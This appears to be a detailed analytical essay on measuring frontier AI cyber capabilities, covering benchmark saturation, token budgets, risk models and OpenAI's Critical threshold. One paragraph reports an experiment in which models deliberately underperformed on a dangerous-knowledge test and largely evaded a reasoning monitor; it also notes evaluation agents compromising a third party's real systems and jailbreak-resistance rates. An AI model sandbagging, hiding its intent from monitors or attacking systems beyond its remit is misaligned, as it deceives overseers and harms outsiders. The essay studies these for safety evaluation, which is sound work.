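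Some of Astra's success on ExploitBench may also come from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead ran its code using a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On these newer flaws, which neither model could have memorised, Astra again did much better than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-day vulnerabilities and used them in its exploits.

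ExploitGym is still far from saturated. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The best result in July was about 17%, from Mythos Preview, but that version of the benchmark had 898 tasks and OpenAI's had 869. Removing 29 tasks could have moved the July score only to between 15% and 18%, so it can't explain the difference. The models were also offline in OpenAI's version, and OpenAI set its own token limit. Those changes could have affected the scores more, in either direction.

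### How elicitation changes the answer

Whether a test is saturated depends on how hard the evaluators try to get results from the model. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that better elicitation had raised success on InterCode-CTF, a collection of hacking puzzles, from 40% to 92%. A designer who saw only the 40% result would have expected the collection to stay useful for years, but it was already nearly saturated, especially since several of its tasks were known to be broken.

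The token budget can have a similar effect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reports that models from before November 2025 often stopped improving early in a run because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

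In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so reaching 50% would take roughly 650 million tokens if the pattern continued. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would consider this benchmark far too hard for the model.

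A single run with a large budget is affordable. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. But at that average, 40 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $4,000 per model, and longer tasks cost more. To avoid paying for tokens that achieve nothing, Irregular calculates the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, and usually falls as the budget grows. It rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. Successes are cheapest at the budget where this cost is lowest, but the model may still solve hard tasks with a larger budget, so a test of its limits shouldn't stop there.

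In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the best models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. It is an extrapolation if the longest task in the suite was still 12 hours, and AISI used a fitting method that penalises extreme values, which helps keep an estimate finite when failures are rare.

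The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time from eight months to five. A low cap leaves enough failures to compare models, but it can make progress at the frontier look slower than it is.

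Evaluators should run each test with at least two budgets, a fixed low one for comparing models over time and one high enough that the success rate has stopped rising. AISI calls the second a "minimum informative budget". If the success rate is still rising when the run ends, a score of 60% is only a lower bound. On ExploitBench, a lower budget might not have separated the models again, because Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

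A model could also score low on purpose. OpenAI told its models to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment doesn't show that models would do this unprompted, but it does mean that unsolved tasks don't prove a test is still hard enough to separate models.

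### A stage that the total hides

Irregular's Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 single tasks, look almost saturated if one success is enough to count a task as solved. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them (91%), so the suite would be due for retirement under the rule of six unsolved tasks.

The results by domain, however, show that only part of the suite is saturated. Astra averaged 100% on network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evasion, one point above GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of the tasks that Astra never solved must be evasion tasks, because it had no failures in the other domains. Retiring the whole suite would remove the only tasks that can still measure improvement, and evasion is the domain that matters most against a company that watches its network.

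Irregular doesn't explain why evasion did not improve while everything else did. Developers may have trained their models mostly on tasks with a clear result, such as a working exploit, whereas a model that triggers an alert often gets no sign that it has done so. The two unsolved tasks could also be broken or far too hard. Having a human expert attempt them would settle that and show whether the evasion score can still rise by 48 points or by much less.

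The same problem appears on a smaller scale in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench. Astra solved four of the five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of the 14 file parsers, and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic. Its total of 10 out of 22 leaves room for improvement, but the next model can gain only one task on runtimes. Three proxies were too few for a meaningful measurement from the start.

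### Keeping a benchmark alive

Designers should apply the retirement threshold to each stage separately. A workable rule is to stop using a stage's score to compare the strongest models once the best model, given a large token budget, leaves fewer than six working tasks unsolved. The stage then needs new tasks, even if that model's score on the whole benchmark is only 60%. A stage with fewer than six tasks can't meet this standard, so reports should present its results only as examples of what a model did.

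A reserve of unsolved tasks delays saturation. The tasks should be ones that no current model solves but at least one person has, because a task that nobody has solved may be impossible. The reserve needs at least six tasks, and with only six, the next model would have to solve all of them to show a clear improvement. With 12, solving half would be enough, provided the model does no worse on the other tasks. FrontierCyber's Elite band, where neither Astra nor Sol solved anything, contains only seven challenges, according to OpenAI. A successor would have to solve at least six of them to show a clear improvement on that band alone.

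The reserve also has to allow for how fast models improve. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a suite whose longest tasks take 12 hours needs tasks of about 70 hours to stay ahead for another year. Timing three experts on each of ten such tasks would take 2,100 hours of skilled work, if all the experts finish. This is one reason designers rely so heavily on estimated completion times for long tasks.

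To keep old and new scores comparable, a designer should save the tasks, grading program, scaffold and token budget under one version number, and change that number whenever any of them changes. OpenAI updated its scoring method and test infrastructure for ExploitBench between two system cards, which slightly raised scores overall. A reader who compared Astra's score in the new card with Sol's in the old one would mistake the increase from these updates for progress. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of the older models, so the model needs a version number as well.

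When a new set of tasks replaces an old one, evaluators should run several models on both. In this invented example, they run an older and a newer model on both sets.

| Model | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% | 40% |
| Newer model | 97% | 70% |

The newer model's odds of success are about 3.5 times the older model's on both sets, so the improvement is the same. It shows up as seven points on the old set, or about three tasks out of 40, and as 30 points on the new set, or 12 tasks. Without the overlap, a reader would see only that the best score had fallen from 90% to 70%. The models used for the link have to fail some tasks in each set, because a score of 100% on one set can't be converted into a score on the other. Evaluators therefore need to start the overlap before the old set is fully saturated.

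OpenAI did something similar in its biology tests. It explained what was wrong with two retired evaluations and reported their results one last time, alongside results for the new ones. But the system card gives no final scores for the two retired cyber tests.

Retired tasks remain useful for weaker models. AISI still uses its self-contained tasks and The Last Ones to compare open-weight models with closed ones. The lag of four to seven months mentioned earlier comes from this comparison, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. This method works only while the older closed models score below the ceiling. Once an open model reaches 100%, the tasks can show that it has caught up with every older closed model that also scored 100%, but not which of them it most resembles.

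Old tasks can also reveal regressions. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though average scores rose. A developer who discards every easy task won't notice if a new model has lost a skill.

### Open targets and harder ranges

Real software without planted flaws is the obvious replacement for a saturated set, because no designer has to invent a task that is hard enough. The 140 unsolved challenges in FrontierCyber leave far more room for improvement than any of the fixed sets, but nobody knows how many of them can be solved. If half of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges have no flaw that can feasibly be found, the highest achievable score is 50%, and a model that scores 38% has already solved about three quarters of the solvable challenges.

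These tasks also get used up when models solve them, because evaluators report each new flaw to the software's maker. All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were zero-days when OpenAI tested Astra, and OpenAI was already disclosing them. Evaluators therefore need new software for a set of open targets after each strong model, whereas they can reuse a fixed set of puzzles for years if it stays secret.

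Time to success can still separate models when the success rate can't. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, the model gained higher permissions on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. A later model that needs two hours instead of 12 would show clear progress, at least if evaluators repeat the runs. Each result is a single case, and together they provide little evidence of how often the model would succeed on other software.

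Harder ranges have a known goal and test the whole attack, but they can saturate abruptly. When the success rate jumps from 0% to 100% between two models, as it did on Zero Energy, it shows that the models differ but not by how much. It also can't be used to rank models on the same side of the jump against each other.

A designer can make that jump more gradual by running the same range in several configurations. AISI could start with the version that the models solved, then correct the router fault, switch on the missing Windows protections, install the latest updates, and finally add people or AI agents who respond to alerts. If each step makes the attack harder, a model that fails the last version may still pass the second or third. This would cost much less than building five new networks, but because the versions share a layout, a model that learns it might do well on all five. Mathur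 reports that AISI already plans stronger isolation between parts of the network. In May, AISI also announced work on active defences for its ranges.

Results from late 2026 show why neither replacement is enough alone. GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster than GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, but *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's system card, reports that it did no better on Irregular's tests. A ceiling could explain this on the Atomic Challenges other than those on evasion. It is a weaker explanation for FrontierCyber, because GPT-6 Astra left most of those challenges unsolved, though it would still be plausible if few of the unsolved ones have a flaw that anyone could find. GPT-6.2 Astra may be faster at attacking networks but no better at discovering flaws. To find out, an evaluator would need unsolved tasks for each skill, including some that a human expert has shown to be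 solvable.

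## From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

How much damage a model could cause depends partly on its skill. It also depends on how many people want to attack, how often they try and what their victims stand to lose. The Frontier Model Forum counts the step from test results to risk among the field's open questions, and most developers set thresholds on capability because risk is harder to measure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to take that step for nine kinds of attack. The study, led by the research organisation SaferAI, multiplies four factors:

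expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is calculated from the ATT&CK tactics it needs. Experts estimate the chance of succeeding at each tactic, given success at the one before, and multiplying these estimates gives the chance of completing the whole chain.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each try to extort 20 companies a year. They get into 25% of the companies, run their malware in 40% of those, and reach valuable data in half of the companies where the malware runs. An attempt therefore succeeds 5% of the time. At $200,000 per success, the expected loss is $20 million a year before a capable AI model becomes available.

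| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change | What a benchmark contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 | Almost nothing |
| Attempts per attacker | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 | The time and cost of a run |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | × 2 | Evidence on the stages it tests |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $240,000 | × 1.2 | Almost nothing |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $108 million | × 5.4 | |

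The chance of success doubles here because the malware step rises from 40% to 80%. A benchmark of malware tasks could provide evidence only for that change. An analyst who changed only the chance of success would estimate a loss of $40 million and miss most of the increase. Murray and colleagues compare the factors by their logarithms because the factors multiply. By that measure, the chance of success accounts for 41% of the increase (ln 2 / ln 5.4).

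Even the 80% is an estimate, not a direct test result. A model that solves 80% of malware puzzles does not give criminals an 80% chance of getting malware to work inside a company, so somebody has to estimate how the puzzle score relates to the chance of success.

Averages can also hide which attackers benefit from AI. Of the 2,000 attempts without AI, amateurs might make 1,800 and succeed in 1% of them, while professionals make 200 and succeed in 41%, for 18 and 82 successes respectively. If AI doubled the amateurs' success rate, total successes would rise by 18%, compared with 82% if it doubled the professionals' rate. For this reason, Murray and colleagues build separate models for different attackers and targets, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

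They assume that attackers have full access to the model and suggest adding a factor for safeguards later. That factor should apply only to the added loss, since criminals who can't use the model will keep attacking as before. If safeguards kept out 70% of would-be users, the loss in the example would be $20 million plus 30% of the added $88 million, or about $46 million.

Estimates of harm also depend on the baseline. Jackson and colleagues criticise developers who compare each new model with earlier AI systems instead of with a world without AI. If five successive releases each raised the expected loss by 20%, each increase might look tolerable, but the loss would have grown to about 2.5 times its original size.

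### What experts made of five puzzles

In an earlier pilot, some of the same researchers asked experts to translate puzzle results into an attacker's chance of success. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company. The scenario has six parts: the number of groups, their attempts per year, getting in, developing and deploying malware, achieving the goal, and the economic damage. The pilot covered only the development and deployment of malware.

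The researchers chose five Cybench puzzles that the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise their estimate.

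Seven experts stayed to the end, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The table averages the final answers of the five experts who gave an estimate for each of the first four puzzles.

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
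| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are too isolated to resemble malware development, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. If nothing else in the loss model changes, the answers in the last row multiply the expected loss by 2.3 for Group A and 1.3 for Group B. Both groups had the same information about the model's abilities, so more puzzles would not have settled their disagreement.

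The members of each group had also heard one another's arguments before giving their final answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered separately. One participant's answer on the easiest puzzle went from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

Group A's estimate fell slightly between the second and third puzzles, although a model that can solve a harder puzzle should be at least as useful. One member explained that the third puzzle was more tedious than creative, and that a model able to solve the second might be more helpful for malware. The researchers had asked about the model's overall ability, but the experts were partly judging each puzzle's relevance.

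Murray and colleagues estimate a 30% to 35% chance of success with the models of early 2025, and a 40% to 65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. These estimates use data on puzzle results and human solve times, but the 25% baseline and the link between puzzles and malware are judgments, as is the decision to leave out whether criminals could get past the model's safeguards.

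### Nine scenarios and simulated experts

The larger study applied the same approach to all the factors at once. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, the researchers approached 43 human experts. Nine made two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. Each expert faced up to 50 questions, because the scenario had ten factors and the researchers asked about five levels of AI capability.

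Because this took so much work, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts for the other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates.

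With the best AI of autumn 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the attackers, but the researchers also found a statistical cause. Some baselines included a small chance of very large values, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that excluded those values, so the average fell even where the typical value hardly changed.

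The researchers used Cybench or BountyBench for every factor because they had no suitable benchmark for skills such as deceiving people. A model's ability to solve a cryptography puzzle is weak evidence of how many people will take up extortion. The scale also ends at the hardest puzzle they selected, so two models that solve it get the same estimate, even if one is far more capable. Murray and colleagues state that no objective data link benchmark scores to changes in these factors, and they advise against using their numbers for decisions. The published estimates still let critics identify the exact factor they dispute, which is hard to do with a label like "high risk".

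### Bayesian networks

A product of four averages can't show how the factors influence one another. For instance, better email filters lower the success rate, and may also lead attackers to send more emails. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues' larger study also uses in a simple form. A network consists of variables, each with a set of possible states, and arrows that show which variables influence which. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its states, given the states of the variables that point to it.

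The smallest useful network for phishing has two variables: whether a capable AI system wrote an email and whether the recipient clicks the link. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked links in emails from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose AI writes 30% of all phishing emails. The overall click rate is 0.3 × 54% + 0.7 × 12%, or about 25%. If a new model raises the AI share to 80%, the click rate rises to about 46%.

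The network also works backwards, from outcome to cause. With an AI share of 30%, an email that someone clicked on has about a 66% chance of being AI-written (16.2 / 24.6). An investigator can reason this way to trace an incident to its likely causes. An analyst can also change one variable at a time to see which affects the result most.

The two click rates come from an experiment, but the 30% and 80% are invented, and no benchmark measures them. The click rates also don't measure how often passwords are stolen. A realistic network would have many more variables, each with its own table, and expert opinion would be the only source for most of them.

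Jackson and colleagues would treat an expert's opinion as a small data set. If an expert puts the success rate of a stage at 30%, the analyst might count this as ten observed attacks, three of which succeeded. If 12 of 20 real attacks then succeed, the combined estimate is 15 out of 30, or 50%. If the analyst had counted the same opinion as 100 attacks, the estimate would be 42 out of 120, or 35%. Until there are many real cases, the estimate depends heavily on how many attacks the opinion counts as.

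They suggest basing the weight on the expert's own confidence, which is risky. In the ransomware study, some experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others showed almost no such relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. The group's average could be wrong too, but these differences suggest stated confidence doesn't mean the same thing from one expert to the next.

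Even the existing data on phishing are hard to use. Jackson and colleagues cite an industry count that rose from about 275,000 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. AI may have contributed, but we can't tell from the count how much of the rise it caused, and security companies have a commercial reason to emphasise threats. A network could give the probability that the risk is "intolerable" as evidence comes in. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that society has to decide where that level begins, since statistics can't settle it.

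### DeepMind's cost score

Rodriguez and colleagues instead propose estimating how much a model changes the cost of an attack. For each bottleneck from their survey, they would measure how long the model takes compared with a person or an ordinary tool, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. They would combine these results into a "cost differential score", with a higher score meaning that the model could do more to reduce the cost of attacks. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they report the success rates described earlier and an illustrative chart of possible savings by attack type and stage, but no numerical score.

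Turning a success rate into a cost is harder than it sounds. Suppose a stage takes $20,000 of an expert's time, and a model that solves 20% of test tasks can attempt it for $500. The expert can tell immediately whether the attempt has worked. (These numbers are invented.)

If the model always solves one kind of task and never the others, retrying is useless. The expert tries the model once on each task and does the remaining 80% by hand, at an average cost of $500 + 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,500, which saves about 18%. But if every attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the expert can retry until one works, at an average cost of $2,500, which saves about 88%. Both cases produce the same 20% score, so an evaluator who wants to estimate costs has to report the results of repeated attempts at each task.

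Some developers have set thresholds in these terms. According to Jackson and colleagues, Magic's threshold is a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days at least tenfold. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, but later dropped this measure. In the case where retrying is useless, the model would need a success rate of 92.5% to make the stage ten times cheaper.

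The method relies on judgment for the human costs, the difficulty of the tasks and the weight of each stage. It also doesn't estimate harm. To estimate how many more attacks a lower price would cause, an analyst would need to know how attackers respond to prices, and the score doesn't include that information.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

None of these methods produced the most consequential judgment about a model's cyber capabilities in 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's highest level, Critical, if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and writing working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is devising and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

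On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, citing internal test results from the previous few days and expert assessments. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. The August statement required much less evidence, since it meant only that OpenAI couldn't show Astra to be below the threshold, but it was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls.

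| Part of the threshold | Evidence | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and two zero-days found during a benchmark | Very little |
| Many critical systems | The same browser and operating system, plus other software in benchmarks | How many are "many", and which systems are critical |
| No human intervention | Automated tests and expert-led assessments | How much preparation and help the experts may provide |
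| Complete attacks on hardened targets | Irregular's scenarios and, from December, AISI's Zero Energy range | Whether simulated networks are close enough to real ones |
| Novel strategies | No direct test | What counts as novel |

The first three rows belong to the first condition and the last two to the second. Most of the evidence OpenAI presented in September, especially the browser and operating-system attacks described earlier, concerns the first condition. The browser attack also escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it seems, because that benchmark uses known flaws and so doesn't test whether a model can find new ones.

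The conclusion seems reasonable to me for the first condition, but the wording left OpenAI a lot of room to interpret it. The framework requires "many" systems and no human intervention. In September, OpenAI described Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker standard because a person could still choose the target, prepare the tools and step in occasionally. For the second condition, the Zero Energy result is strong evidence of complete attacks on a hardened network, but it came three months after the decision. Also, nobody defended that network, and a router fault made it easier to enter.

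The threshold also contains no estimate of expected loss. OpenAI still had to decide whether its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it concluded that they did. Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could try 20 such requests and each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 83%. OpenAI also screens requests with programs and monitors accounts, so the true figure should be lower. An estimate of harm would need to account for how much lower, which can't be determined from the refusal rate.

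### Checking scores against real attacks

A score has predictive validity if it predicts the real outcome it stands for. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking this directly by giving a risk model only the information available before an incident and seeing whether it would have predicted the incident. They name two 2025 campaigns, both discovered by Anthropic, as candidates for this test.

In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points, broke into networks, stole passwords and data, and wrote ransom notes that demanded up to $500,000. In the second, which Anthropic reported in November, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against government agencies and technology companies.

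The benchmark scores of early 2025 gave little warning of the first campaign. Leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench, and the experts in the malware pilot thought that models of that period added only 5 to 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of success. That estimate is consistent with the campaign because the pilot covered a single step against a large company, while this criminal could try many organisations quickly. Cybench doesn't measure the number of attempts an attacker can make, which increases with speed and persistence.

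Cases like these show that AI-assisted attacks happen, but not how often they succeed. If the criminal seriously tried to attack 34 organisations, 17 successes would be a rate of 50%, but if he tried 3,400, the rate would be 0.5%. The same benchmark score could look accurate against the first rate and far too high against the second.

Google's 2026 reports of AI-developed exploits and automated attacks confirm that attackers use the skills that exploit benchmarks measure. But this evidence has the same gap, because investigators rarely know how many similar attempts failed.

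Few attacks may follow a high score even if the test measured the risk correctly, because the score may lead the developer to restrict the model and software makers to repair their products. A fair comparison of scores with later attacks would have to record who had access to each model and which software flaws remained unfixed.

At least one forecast can be compared with a later result. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2022 model by Lohn and Jackson in which AI phishing matched human experts' 30% click rate only under optimistic assumptions about AI progress. Within about two years, researchers reported the experiment with the 54% click rate, in which the automated system performed as well as human experts. Progress was at least as fast as in the optimistic scenario. The two click rates aren't directly comparable, because click rates depend on the recipients and the emails.

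Results against real targets provide another check on benchmark scores. Astra's zero-day exploits show that its success on benchmarks of known flaws carries over to finding and exploiting new flaws in real software. OpenAI also acknowledges that agents taking one of its cyber evaluations compromised a third party's real systems. Almost no one has tested whether success on a simulated network predicts success against a defended company.

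Evaluators could test how well range scores predict success against real networks by running authorised attacks on companies that agree to take part, using several models with different range scores. If a model got into 6 of 30 companies, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 8% to 39%. Even an interval this wide would reveal a large gap between the model's success rate on company networks and its success rate on a range it solves every time. The companies would have to be reasonably typical, and those with the worst security may be the least likely to volunteer.

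The third check is whether human uplift studies find larger effects for models that score higher. These studies are practical only when the expected effect is large. Researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 25% to 30%. They would need about 330 per group for a rise to 35%, and about 35 for a rise to 58%, which was Group A's estimate for the fourth puzzle. Small studies could therefore have shown which group of experts was closer to the truth about a strong model, but not whether the models of early 2025 had any effect.

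Uplift studies cannot test some attackers, since no researcher can recruit a state's best hackers and assign half of them to work without AI. They also cover only models that already exist. Murray and colleagues defend their use of benchmarks partly on the ground that experts can estimate the effect of a score no model has reached yet. Those estimates would be more trustworthy if the same experts' earlier estimates had matched the results of uplift studies.

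### Defenders and the cost of being noticed

One argument that tests overstate the risk is that most of them don't penalize a model for being detected. A model loses nothing by setting off alarms in a puzzle or an undefended range, whereas a criminal who sets them off in a company's network may lose access, expensive tools or their freedom. The company may also fix the flaw, so other attackers can no longer use it.

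These consequences affect the number of attempts as well as the chance of success. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and, after each one, there is a 10% chance that the authorities or the attacker's service providers shut down the operation. The attacker then makes ten attempts on average and succeeds in 0.5 of them. If the chance of a shutdown is 50% instead, the attacker averages two attempts and 0.1 successes. The expected loss is five times lower, but the model's test score is the same.

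One reply is that many victims wouldn't respond. The retailer Target ignored its alerts, and small businesses often have nobody to read them. An undefended range is fairly realistic for such victims. Attackers abroad may also have little to fear from the police. The objection is much stronger for attacks on banks, armed forces and other organisations that watch their networks closely, and for spying, which fails if anyone discovers it.

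A second reply is that AI could make being noticed matter less, by letting attackers replace exposed tools and accounts cheaply. The nine-scenario study used one language model to simulate several experts, and its answers predicted little effect of this kind. The reason given was that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit how many attacks each group could attempt. The number of attempts per group was never the main source of the increase in any scenario. These answers are weak evidence because they all came from one model.

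Defenders can also use AI, but Murray and colleagues left defenders' response out of the calculation, citing evidence that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That may hold for the first months after a release, but an estimate of yearly loss also covers the months after defenders catch up.

### Attackers who get more out of a model

The opposite objection is that attackers will do better than the evaluators did. Better prompts, tools and budgets have raised scores substantially, and a determined attacker can combine a model with existing hacking software. Jackson and colleagues point out that evaluations usually establish only a lower bound on what a model can do.

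Most automated tests also have the model work alone, but people were in charge of both campaigns of 2025. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model always completes nine but never the tenth. It scores zero on the whole attack. With a partner who can do the missing step half of the time, the two succeed together in 50% of attempts. A person can also notice when the model is stuck, correct a wrong assumption or make a phone call.

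Group B's argument is a partial reply to this objection. Many criminals are worse at using models than the specialists who test them, and they may not be able to tell a working exploit from one that only looks as if it works. A score that AISI or a developer obtained with a good scaffold and a large budget can therefore be higher than an ordinary criminal would achieve. This reply doesn't apply to well-funded groups, and it is weaker once someone publishes or sells a good scaffold, because unskilled attackers can then use that scaffold too.

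The two objections don't cancel out, because missing defenders and missing human partners affect different attackers and targets, and nobody has shown that the errors are of similar size. Evaluators could measure both errors by running one cyber range under six conditions. The results below are invented.

| Who attacks | No defenders | Security team that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | 5% |
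| Model alone | 60% | 10% |
| Person with model | 80% | 40% |

A standard test would report only the 60% success rate. That is too high for a model acting alone against a defended network, where it succeeds 10% of the time, and too low for a person and a model working together on an unmonitored network. The test would also leave out the uplift against a defended network, where the model raises the person's success rate from 5% to 40%.

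With 20 runs per condition, this design requires 80 sessions with human attackers and 60 with a security team, and 40 of those sessions need both. That is too many to run for every release, so a developer could run the full design when a model first completes a range that earlier models couldn't, and test the model alone, without defenders, for smaller updates. The results would also give experts better evidence for their estimates than puzzles do.
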